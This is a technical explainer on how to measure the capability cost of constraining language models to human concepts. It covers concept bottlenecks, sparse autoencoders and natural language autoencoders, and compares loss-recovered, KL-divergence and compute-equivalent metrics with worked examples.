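# Metrics for the capability cost of restricting AI representations to human concepts

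## What is constrained, and what counts as a cost

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next word from the last layer's output. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so the intermediate numbers need not match any idea a person would recognise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and see a risk that this gap widens as models grow.

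A human-concept constraint requires some or all of a model's internal information to pass through concepts people can understand. The permitted concepts, labelled features or words make up the concept vocabulary. Information that does not fit the vocabulary may be lost, and the model may then predict worse. Researchers have proposed several measures of this shortfall. Some compare prediction quality directly, some convert the shortfall into computing power, and others estimate how much of the needed information the concepts hold. These measures can give sharply different results for the same system, and not all of them would reveal a shortfall that grows from one model generation to the next.

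### Activations, loss and compute

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Constraints that restrict a model to human concepts usually apply to these activations.

The usual measure of prediction is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token. It is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 at three positions. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77 nats. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.2, which means the predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

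Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should adopt this quantity as a common measure of progress. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A constraint that hampered those skills but not next-token prediction would show no loss of capability by this measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects to comparisons between companies because loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models both need 260 nats for a passage, and one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses are 2.00 and 1.53 nats per token. Comparing a model with a constrained version of itself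 avoids this problem as long as both use the same tokens.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the losses OpenAI had published for its models, measured on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. On that dataset, a constraint that raised the loss by 0.1 nats would have undone more than four years of progress at the old pace, or about eight months at the new one.

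Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text, plus a term for the attention mechanism. Leaving that term out, a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers fit scaling laws to the pattern. A standard form is

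$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, estimated it at 1.86 nats for a family of ordinary models, with a 90% interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. That is a wide range for a number on which long extrapolations lean.

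The examples below use an invented family of models with an irreducible loss of 1.70. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the rest of the loss by a fifth, so if 10²¹ operations give a loss of 2.20, then 10²² give 2.10 and 10²³ give 2.02.

### Three ways to impose human concepts

The most direct method builds the concepts in during training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took a network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays and resized one layer to ten numbers, each representing a clinical finding such as bone spurs. Training pushed each number towards the radiologists' rating of that finding, and a small second network computed the grade from the ten numbers alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that number and see how the grade changes. Language models need a far longer list of concepts. Madsen and colleagues,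 whose largest model is Steerling-8B, used over 33,000 named concepts. They also gave the model unlabelled features and a leftover term. Both are residual channels, which carry information to the output without passing it through the named concepts.

A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, can be added to a model that is already trained. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The experimenter runs the model up to some layer, replaces the activation with that sum, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. People or other models label the features afterwards. These labels can be wrong, and the dictionary restricts the model to *human* concepts only to the extent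 that they are accurate. For example, one feature in the paper was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well for it, although the feature is inactive in many other places where the word appears.

In the newest approach, the natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation in English and a second turns the description back into a vector. The description replaces the dictionary features of a sparse autoencoder, so no labelling step is needed (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to mention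 a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model replaced the rabbit rhyme, most often with "mouse" or "house".

### Cost is a difference between two systems

Measuring the cost of a constraint requires comparing the constrained model with a baseline. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as how much lower an aligned model scores than an unaligned baseline on the same capability. It suggests expressing this drop as the extra inference-time compute needed to make up for it. For example, the tax is 100% if the aligned model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline. The tax is negative when the intervention improves performance.

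The measured cost then depends heavily on the choice of baseline, as experiments by Koh and colleagues show. Besides their work on x-rays, they trained networks to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The "joint" version learned attributes and species together, while the "sequential" version learned the attributes first and froze them before learning the species.

| Model | X-ray grading error (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
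|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential concept bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |

Compared with the standard network, the joint bottleneck is 2.4 percentage points worse on birds and does better on x-rays. But the standard network was not trained on the concept labels, which are extra training data. The network in the second row was trained on them, but its predictions did not have to pass through the concepts. Compared with that network, the joint bottleneck is 3.7 points worse on birds, and its advantage on x-rays shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. The sequential bottleneck is 8.1 points worse on birds. Each of these figures is a defensible measure of the bottleneck's cost.

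Parameters raise the same difficulty. Madsen and colleagues kept the data, optimiser and training schedule the same with and without their concept module. The module holds about 89% of all parameters when the underlying model has 10 million, and about 4% when it has 8 billion. Matching total parameters at the small end would therefore compare a plain model of about 90 million parameters with a constrained model whose core has only 10 million. The apparent capability cost would then fall with scale simply because the module makes up a smaller share of the total. Matching compute is fairer because the budget includes the module's operations. Tuning effort is harder to equalise, since developers have spent years refining training recipes for unconstrained models, and identical settings may not suit both models equally well.

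The comparison can also hold performance fixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared ordinary models with models of similar pretraining loss in which most connections are zero. The parts of the network needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Sparse connections are not human concepts, but the same design can be applied to concept-constrained models by bringing them to the same loss as unconstrained models and measuring the additional resources required.

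When the baseline is a finished model, the measured loss also includes damage that occurs because the layers after an inserted dictionary learned to work with the original activations and now receive approximations. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the damage comes from this mismatch. They kept the dictionary fixed and trained small corrections to the layers after it, using only 15 million tokens. This closed between 30% and 55% of the loss gap in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the corrections were still improving when training stopped. With seven dictionaries inserted at once in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats, which lowered perplexity from about 2,500 to 16.

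Inserting a bottleneck into an already trained model measures the capability lost when the model has not adapted to it, while training with the bottleneck measures the loss that remains after adaptation. The loss after adaptation is the figure needed to decide whether to build constrained models. The loss without adaptation probably overstates it, but is much easier to measure and is often the only figure available for the largest models. Adaptation can also make the features harder to interpret. When trained corrections come before a dictionary, as they must when there are seven dictionaries in a row, they can change what its features represent, so the old labels may no longer fit.

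### What a measured gap contains

A gap in loss or accuracy can combine the effects of four problems. Suppose a bird model with a concept bottleneck confuses two species of gull. Its vocabulary of concepts may lack the mark that distinguishes them, or the network may misread that mark in the photograph even though the vocabulary includes it. The bottleneck may be too narrow, allowing only "yes" or "no" where the shade of grey matters. The network may also be imperfectly optimised.

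On the bird task, missing concepts probably account for little of the performance loss. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so reading them all correctly would identify the species unless two species shared a list. Detecting the attributes is a bigger problem, because the sequential bottleneck gets 3.4% of the 112 attributes wrong, or nearly four per photograph. On the x-rays, the vocabulary is close to complete by design, because radiologists use those same findings to assign the grade. It's therefore not surprising that the constraint didn't reduce performance there, and we can infer little from that result about tasks for which nobody has drawn up the right list. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reported that concept bottleneck models often performed significantly worse than standard networks, especially on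 more complex datasets.

Narrowness is clearest in sparse autoencoders, where the experimenter sets how many features may be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted a law to the reconstruction error of dictionaries for GPT-4. Under that law, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 20% of the variation in the activations unexplained with 32 active features, and about 18% with 128, whether or not people can understand the features. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features, so a gap can grow with model size even if the limits of human understanding don't cause it.

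Better engineering can remove the part of the capability cost that comes from imperfect optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of a dictionary's features stopped activating during training. With countermeasures, only 7% did in their largest dictionary. A subtler problem is that developers usually train autoencoders to copy activations rather than to preserve the model's predictions, which matter more. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a finished autoencoder lowers the loss. A small correction layer placed after the autoencoder achieved roughly 60% of the same improvement, and combining the two methods added little, which suggests that both were correcting the same error. The unadapted layers in Chen and colleagues' experiments are another example of imperfect optimisation, since nobody had optimised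 the model and dictionary together.

The four parts will not generally add up to the total because they interact. For example, adding a concept to the vocabulary does not help if the network cannot detect it. Over time, better methods should shrink the optimisation part, while the missing-concept part could grow if stronger models come to depend on distinctions that people have no words for. A flat total could hide both trends. Separating the parts requires control experiments, such as a bottleneck of equal width with no human labels.

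### What a good metric must do

A metric needs a meaningful zero. A cost of zero should mean that the constrained model does exactly as well as a fair baseline, and a negative cost should mean that the constraint helped. Scores from 0 to 1 also need a sensible lower end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score their reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy. Gao and colleagues objected to another common choice for the lower end, the model's loss after its activation is replaced with zeros, because that replacement damages the model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction scores well against it.

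The unit should also mean the same thing for weak and strong models, and nats do not. In the invented family above, a gap of 0.08 nats means that a constrained model trained with 10²³ operations only matches an unconstrained one trained with a tenth of the compute. At 10²⁵ operations, the same gap means it matches one trained with about a thirtieth. If the gap stayed at 0.08 nats across generations, the constraint's effect would look stable on a chart of losses, while the wasted compute grew both in absolute terms and as a share of the total.

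The hardest requirement for the metric is to isolate the human part of the constraint, because a model can formally satisfy a bottleneck while passing on information that the human concepts don't express. The joint bottleneck of Koh and colleagues passes on real-valued scores, and training can adjust those scores to help the final prediction. The scores may therefore come to hold more information than their labels convey, which researchers call leakage. Something similar can happen when the bottleneck is English text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, against 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, against about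 0.8 for the full system, so most of the full system's score could be reached without describing anything. The paper's other evaluations gave no sign that the copying was doing much harm yet.

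## Fraction of loss recovered

The standard score for a sparse autoencoder inserted into a finished model is the fraction of loss recovered. The scale runs from 0, for a model with the chosen activation knocked out, to 1, for the intact model:

$$\text{fraction of loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{constrained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Measuring the fraction of loss recovered takes three runs over the same text. The first uses the unmodified model and gives the original loss. The second replaces the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and gives the constrained loss. The third replaces those activations with zeros, which is called ablation, and gives the ablated loss. For the text, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, none from the autoencoder's training data.

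Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the autoencoder is 3, and the ablated loss is 13. The score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or about 91%, even though the autoencoder raises perplexity from 7.4 to 20.1 and cuts the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by a factor of 2.7. The score is high only because ablation raises the loss by 11 nats, so the autoencoder's one-nat increase is small by comparison.

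Published losses show the same effect. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) used transcoders to replace every MLP in a language model that identifies cell types. The loss was 2.48 nats originally, 4.63 with the transcoders and 12.67 with the MLPs removed. The transcoders therefore recovered 79% of the loss, but perplexity rose from about 12 to about 103.

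### The choice of ablation baseline

Zero ablation does the most damage in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Zeroing it partway through the model erases everything computed so far, including the information about which words are in the input. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, reports doing this at four depths in Google's Gemma-7B, which raised the loss from 2.54 nats to between 12.5 and 30.4. Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would give a loss of about 12.5 nats. The ablated model was therefore no better than a uniform guess at one depth and much worse at the other three.

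Mean ablation replaces each activation with the average activation over a dataset. If mean ablation gave a loss of 7 nats in the example above, the same autoencoder would score (7 − 3)/(7 − 2), or 80%. The difference between the two baselines is larger for very poor autoencoders. An autoencoder with no active features outputs the same vector for every token. If that vector is the average activation, its loss is 7 nats, so it would score 0 against mean ablation but 55% against zero ablation, despite passing on no information about the text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues considered mean ablation better justified for this reason, but they kept zero ablation to match an earlier definition.

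To measure the ablated loss, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced activations with their average over the current batch of text instead of with zeros. They argue that zeros push a network outside its normal range of activations and can disrupt the mechanism that tracks token positions. Some of the ablated loss then comes from this malfunction, which raises the autoencoder's score. Batch averages have a smaller problem, because the average of a small batch, or of one on a single subject, carries some information about the text, which can lower the ablated loss and therefore the score.

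Papers from 2026 use different baselines. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset average, while *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still used zeros. Readers therefore need to check which baseline a paper used to interpret a figure such as "95% recovered".

### Raw loss difference and KL divergence

The simplest alternative is to drop the denominator and report the constrained loss minus the original loss, which is 1 nat in the example. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested this difference may be more informative and adopted it in later work. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the splice cost. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* keeps a mean-ablation denominator but reports the share of the loss that the autoencoder fails to recover. A fall from 98% to 96% recovered then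 appears as a doubling of the unrecovered share, from 2% to 4%.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' full predictions, where the loss looks only at the correct token. At each position it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_{\text{original}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{original}}(v)}{p_{\text{constrained}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens in the model's vocabulary, and researchers average the result over positions. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. The constrained model also gives the correct token 0.5 but swaps the other two. The loss is 0.69 nats in both cases, while the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence can therefore detect changes that leave the loss untouched.

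Ognev and colleagues reported both loss recovered and KL divergence for a single dictionary shared among four language models of roughly a billion parameters each. On Qwen3, the shared dictionary recovered 95.8% of the loss, compared with 97.4% for an autoencoder trained for that model alone. Its KL divergence was two thirds higher (0.309 against 0.186), and its unrecovered share of the loss was about 60% higher (4.2% against 2.6%), so the difference in loss recovered looks smaller than the difference in KL divergence mainly because of the choice of scale. On OLMo-2, another of the models, two earlier methods for sharing a dictionary ranked differently on the two measures. The crosscoder recovered slightly more of the loss than SPARC (93.7% against 93.3%) but had the higher KL divergence (0.569 against 0.522).

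KL divergence penalizes every departure from the original model's predictions, even one that improves them. It also only makes sense when there is an original model to imitate. A concept bottleneck model trained from scratch has none, and its predictions could differ from a standard network's without being worse.

A further objection is that equal KL divergence can mean more lost structure in a stronger model. Common, easy tokens dominate the average, so a strong model could lose many specialised mechanisms and still predict most text well. Suppose a weak model loses a rule of grammar that matters at one token in ten, which adds 1 nat of divergence each time. Its average divergence is 0.1 nats. A stronger model could reach the same average by losing twenty specialised skills, each of which matters at one token in a thousand and adds 5 nats there. The argument applies equally to the raw loss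 difference. If it is right, a constant value of either metric across model generations need not mean a constant loss of capability. The argument is hard to test directly because there is no agreed way to count a model's mechanisms, but running ordinary benchmarks on the constrained model would at least show which skills had declined.

### Which comparisons are valid

For a given model, layer and set of text, the original and ablated losses are fixed, so the score is a linear function of the constrained loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that autoencoders therefore rank in the same order whether the experimenter uses zero ablation, mean ablation or the raw loss difference. They found that their gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as the older design for comparable fidelity, and a different baseline would not have changed that result.

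The fraction of loss recovered is a good tool for this kind of work. It takes three runs of an existing model and needs no scaling law, unlike a conversion into training compute, which makes the GPT-4 autoencoder look far worse. Unlike the fraction of variance explained, it also weights errors by their effect on predictions. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction and came from a few extremely large values. The autoencoders failed to explain 33% of the remaining variance.

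The ranking no longer holds when the denominator changes. In the table below, the ablated losses come from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' measurements of Gemma-7B, whose original loss was 2.543 nats. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical autoencoder that adds 0.02 nats to the loss at each site.

| Site | Loss after zero ablation (nats) | Fraction of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 13 | 2.557 | −0.43 |
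| MLP, layer 13 | 2.588 | 0.56 |
| MLP, layer 27 | 26.111 | 0.999 |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.359 | 0.999 |

The damage to the model's predictions is identical in every row. Removing the layer-13 attention output raises the loss by only 0.014 nats, so an autoencoder that raises it by 0.02 does worse than removing the output and gets a negative score. Even between the two MLP layers, the denominators differ by a factor of more than 500. Ablated loss also varies between models, and papers use different text, passage lengths and layers. A score of 97% in one paper may therefore represent more damage than a score of 90% in another.

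Scores can also exceed 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw this at the attention output of layer 27, where even replacing the activations with their average reduced the loss. They attributed it to a mismatch between the text used to train the autoencoder and Gemma's own training data. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), all but one of the autoencoder types tested reached full recovery, so the score could not show which of these changed the model's predictions least. The paper also reports a KL score.

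A high score is weak evidence that the features mean anything to people. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders whose dictionaries stayed close to their random starting values. They closely matched fully trained autoencoders of a standard type on loss and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them. The fraction of loss recovered measures how much of the model's performance a bottleneck preserves, whether or not the bottleneck consists of human concepts.

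### Reconstructing several layers at once

Most published scores are for one layer, but passing all of a model's information through human concepts would mean constraining many layers. The damage then compounds, because each reconstruction changes the input to the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small four-layer language model with an original loss of 2.71 nats. Replacing one MLP with a transcoder added 0.13 to 0.19 nats on average, depending on the number of active features. Replacing all four added 0.56 to 0.99 nats. Four times the single-layer increase would be only 0.52 to 0.76 nats, so the errors appear to have compounded.

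When transcoders replace several parts of a model, the result also depends on whether each one receives the original model's activations or the modified model's, which contain errors from earlier replacements. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained on original activations added as little as 0.18 nats to the loss when tested the same way, but roughly 2.9 to 3.5 nats when errors could propagate. Transcoders trained with propagating errors did badly on original activations because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. The test with propagating errors is the relevant one for measuring how much capability a human-concept constraint removes, because feeding in original activations requires running the unconstrained model alongside, and its information bypasses the features.

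Imitating individual layers well doesn't guarantee a good overall model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with MLPs that used only some of their original neurons. The transcoders' layer-by-layer error fell between those of two neuron-based versions, but the whole model's KL divergence was substantially higher with transcoders than with any neuron-based version. Part of that gap may come from training, which penalised KL divergence when fitting corrections to the replacement models.

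*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) worked on only one MLP of a 160-million-parameter model, expecting that rewriting all of them would make the model unusable. More recent methods do better, but the loss is still large. Barez and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. For a given prompt, researchers can make the resulting model match the original exactly by copying over the original's attention patterns and correcting the remaining error at each layer, but these corrections are a residual channel. When the model uses the reconstructions alone, its top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts.

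## Compute-equivalent gaps

Gao and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. They reported in a footnote that it recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against zero ablation. In the main text, they reported instead that GPT-4 with the autoencoder predicted text only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This was the first prominent use of training compute to measure how much capability a model loses when an interpretability method is applied to it.

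### From loss to compute

To make the conversion, the experimenter fits a curve of loss against compute for unconstrained models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. The experimenter then measures the constrained model's loss on the same text and uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to that loss. The matched-compute fraction is that compute divided by the compute used for the constrained model.

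In the invented family introduced earlier, suppose an autoencoder raised the loss of the model trained with 10²³ operations from 2.02 to 2.10 nats. The matched-compute fraction would be 0.1, the same as for GPT-4. If zero ablation gave a loss of 12 nats, the fraction of loss recovered would still be 99.2%, because zero ablation adds about 10 nats and the autoencoder adds only 0.08, which is as much as a tenfold increase in compute removes.

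Differences between real models can be just as small. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test set of OpenAI's own code, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A constraint that added 0.08 nats on that test set would have raised GPT-4's loss to GPT-3.5's.

The 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from an experiment in which an autoencoder replaced the activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and the later layers had not adapted to it. In smaller models, Chen and colleagues' corrections closed between 30% and 55% of the loss gap. If similar training closed half of GPT-4's gap, the matched-compute fraction would rise from 10% to about 30%, because halving a small gap changes the fraction to roughly its square root. However, the 10% excludes the compute Gao and colleagues used to train the autoencoder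 on activations from 40 billion tokens.

Many later papers still report only nats, but readers can sometimes convert these to compute themselves. Delisle and Tan measured the loss that autoencoders added to nine models, including four from the Pythia family. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. With an autoencoder inserted, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had a loss of 3.205 nats, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified 1.4-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about a fifth of the compute.

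For the smaller models, the conversion needs a fitted curve. One with an irreducible loss of 2.77 nats, in which the rest of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.48, passes within about 0.01 nats of all four original losses. It gives these fractions:

| Pythia model | Original loss (nats) | Loss added by the autoencoder (nats) | Matched-compute fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.82 |
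| 160 million | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.77 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.62 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.19 |

The autoencoder added the least loss to the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but that model lost a larger share of its compute than either of the smaller ones. The curve is flatter at that size, so each nat of added loss takes more compute to offset. This is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from one random seed and a three-parameter curve fitted to four points. The larger models may also have needed larger dictionaries, as Gao and colleagues found for models in the GPT-4 family.

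When developers build a constraint into training, they also have to decide which operations to count. In the sparsest models of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, but training still computes a gradient for every weight. A count that skips the zeros could be hundreds of times lower than the number of operations the hardware performed. The paper's description of these models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" refers to the hardware, and the hardware count is what matters for a developer's budget.

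### Two directions

The matched-compute fraction measures how much compute an unconstrained model would need to do as badly as the constrained one. A developer who intends to build constrained models may care more about the opposite quantity, the extra-compute factor, which is how many times more compute the constrained model needs to do as well as the unconstrained one. Both follow from a scaling law of the form

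$$L(C) = L_\infty + R(C), \qquad R(C) \propto C^{-g}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, $R$ is the part of the loss that more compute can still remove, and $g$ sets how fast it falls.

Suppose a constrained model trained with compute $C$ has a loss $D$ nats above the curve. An unconstrained model with less compute, $C_{\text{match}}$, has the same loss when

$$R(C_{\text{match}}) = R(C) + D$$

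Dividing both sides by $R(C)$ turns the left side into $(C_{\text{match}}/C)^{-g}$, so

$$\text{matched-compute fraction} = \frac{C_{\text{match}}}{C} = \left(1 + \frac{D}{R}\right)^{-1/g}$$

With $R = 0.5$ nats, $D = 0.05$ nats and $g = 0.15$, this is $1.1^{-6.67}$, or about 0.53, so a gap of 0.05 nats is equivalent to losing almost half of the training compute.

The extra-compute factor requires an assumption about how the constrained model improves with scale. One possibility is that the constraint raises the floor, so that the constrained model's loss is $L_\infty + D + R(C)$ at every scale. It then reaches the unconstrained model's loss with compute $C_{\text{need}}$, where

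$$R(C_{\text{need}}) + D = R(C)$$

$$\text{extra-compute factor} = \frac{C_{\text{need}}}{C} = \left(1 - \frac{D}{R}\right)^{-1/g}$$

With the same numbers, the factor is 0.9 to the power −6.67, or about 2.0. As unconstrained models improve, $R$ shrinks and the factor grows, reaching about 100 at $R$ = 0.1. Once $R$ falls to 0.05, the factor is infinite, because the unconstrained model has reached the constrained model's floor and no amount of compute lets the constrained model catch up. The matched-compute fraction at that point is still finite, at about 0.01.

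A constraint might instead waste a fixed share of compute, so that a constrained model performs like an unconstrained one trained with 53% as much compute. The extra-compute factor would then be 1/0.53, or about 1.9, at every scale, and the gap in nats would shrink in proportion to $R$. Distinguishing this case from a raised floor requires measuring constrained models at several scales, because both give a gap of 0.05 nats when $R$ is 0.5. After a hundredfold increase in compute, $R$ would be about 0.25, and the gap would still be 0.05 nats with a raised floor but only 0.025 nats if the constraint wastes a fixed share of compute.

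Given GPT-4's 10%, ten times the compute would make up for the autoencoder only if the autoencoder wastes a fixed fraction of compute. If it raised the loss floor instead, and the scaling exponent $g$ were 0.15 for GPT-4, matching the original GPT-4 would take about 35 times the compute, and no constrained model could match an unconstrained one trained with more than about 370 times GPT-4's compute.

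There is some reason to expect a raised floor if the number of active features stays fixed. Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 includes reconstruction error that would remain even with an arbitrarily large dictionary. In their experiments with a fixed number of active features, the added loss followed a power law in reconstruction error. But the fit covers larger dictionaries for one model, so it doesn't show whether a floor would remain as models grow.

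### Errors in the curve

A poor estimate of the irreducible loss should matter little when the gap is small. In that case, the natural logarithm of the matched-compute fraction is close to $-D/(gR)$, where $gR$ is the slope of the curve at the model's own scale. Data from nearby models determine that slope fairly well, even when they leave the irreducible loss uncertain.

Madsen and colleagues' 90% interval for the irreducible loss of ordinary models runs from about 1.52 to 1.93 nats, but the value chosen within it can make little difference to compute-equivalent gaps. For example, if a model has a loss of 2.36 and a gap of 0.05, and the slope at that point is 0.075 nats for each increase in compute by a factor of *e*, the matched-compute fraction is 0.52 with an irreducible loss of 1.52 and 0.53 with one of 1.93. The extra-compute factor is about 2.0 in both cases.

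The same data can support a precise estimate of a constraint's compute-equivalent gap today but almost no estimate of the scale at which a raised floor makes that gap impossible to close. Unconstrained models would need about 230,000 times more compute to reach the floor if it is at 1.93, and about 50 trillion times more if it is at 1.52.

The matched-compute fraction is also safer because it usually requires only interpolation. The constrained model performs worse than an unconstrained one trained with the same compute, so its loss falls within the range covered by smaller unconstrained models that developers have already trained. The extra-compute factor requires either training a larger constrained model or extrapolating to one.

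### Equal loss and equal ability

The conversion treats two models with the same loss as equally capable, which can be badly wrong for current models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists losses and scores on Anthropic's capability index from Kaplan's article. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. A conversion based on pretraining loss would assign them nearly the same compute. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models.

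These comparisons involve different training after pretraining, so they don't show that a constraint produces the same mismatch, but the loss alone is not enough to rule it out. GPT-4 with an autoencoder has the loss of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, but it may make quite different mistakes. It could retain facts that the smaller model never learned while making grammatical errors that the smaller model would avoid.

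Replacing the loss with success on tasks would address this directly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits scaling laws to pass-at-*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, on tasks such as mathematics and coding. One of its three laws predicts this probability from pretraining compute. An experimenter could measure a constrained model's pass-at-*k* and use that law to find the matching compute. The estimate might depend on *k*, since a constraint that makes a model less reliable would lower pass-at-1 more than pass-at-100.

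Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already used benchmarks in this way, but to measure improvements. To calculate what they call the compute-equivalent gain, they take a model trained with compute $C$, add an enhancement such as a web browser or a better prompt, and estimate the compute $C'$ at which a model without the enhancement would perform equally well. The gain is $C'/C$. The matched-compute fraction is the same ratio with a constraint in place of the enhancement, so GPT-4's autoencoder has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.1.

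Davidson and colleagues often could not fit a full curve, so they used bounds. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools including a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on mathematics. They estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on that task was more than 20. The comparison between the two Pythia models above gives an upper bound instead. If a constrained model loses to a smaller unconstrained one, its fraction is below the smaller model's compute divided by its own.

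Their results also show that a compute equivalent can depend heavily on the task. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human instructions and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but no gain on many more. The effect of a constraint could vary as much across tasks, so someone who wants a constrained model only for, say, reviewing contracts would learn little from a single figure for general web text.

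### A unit that changes

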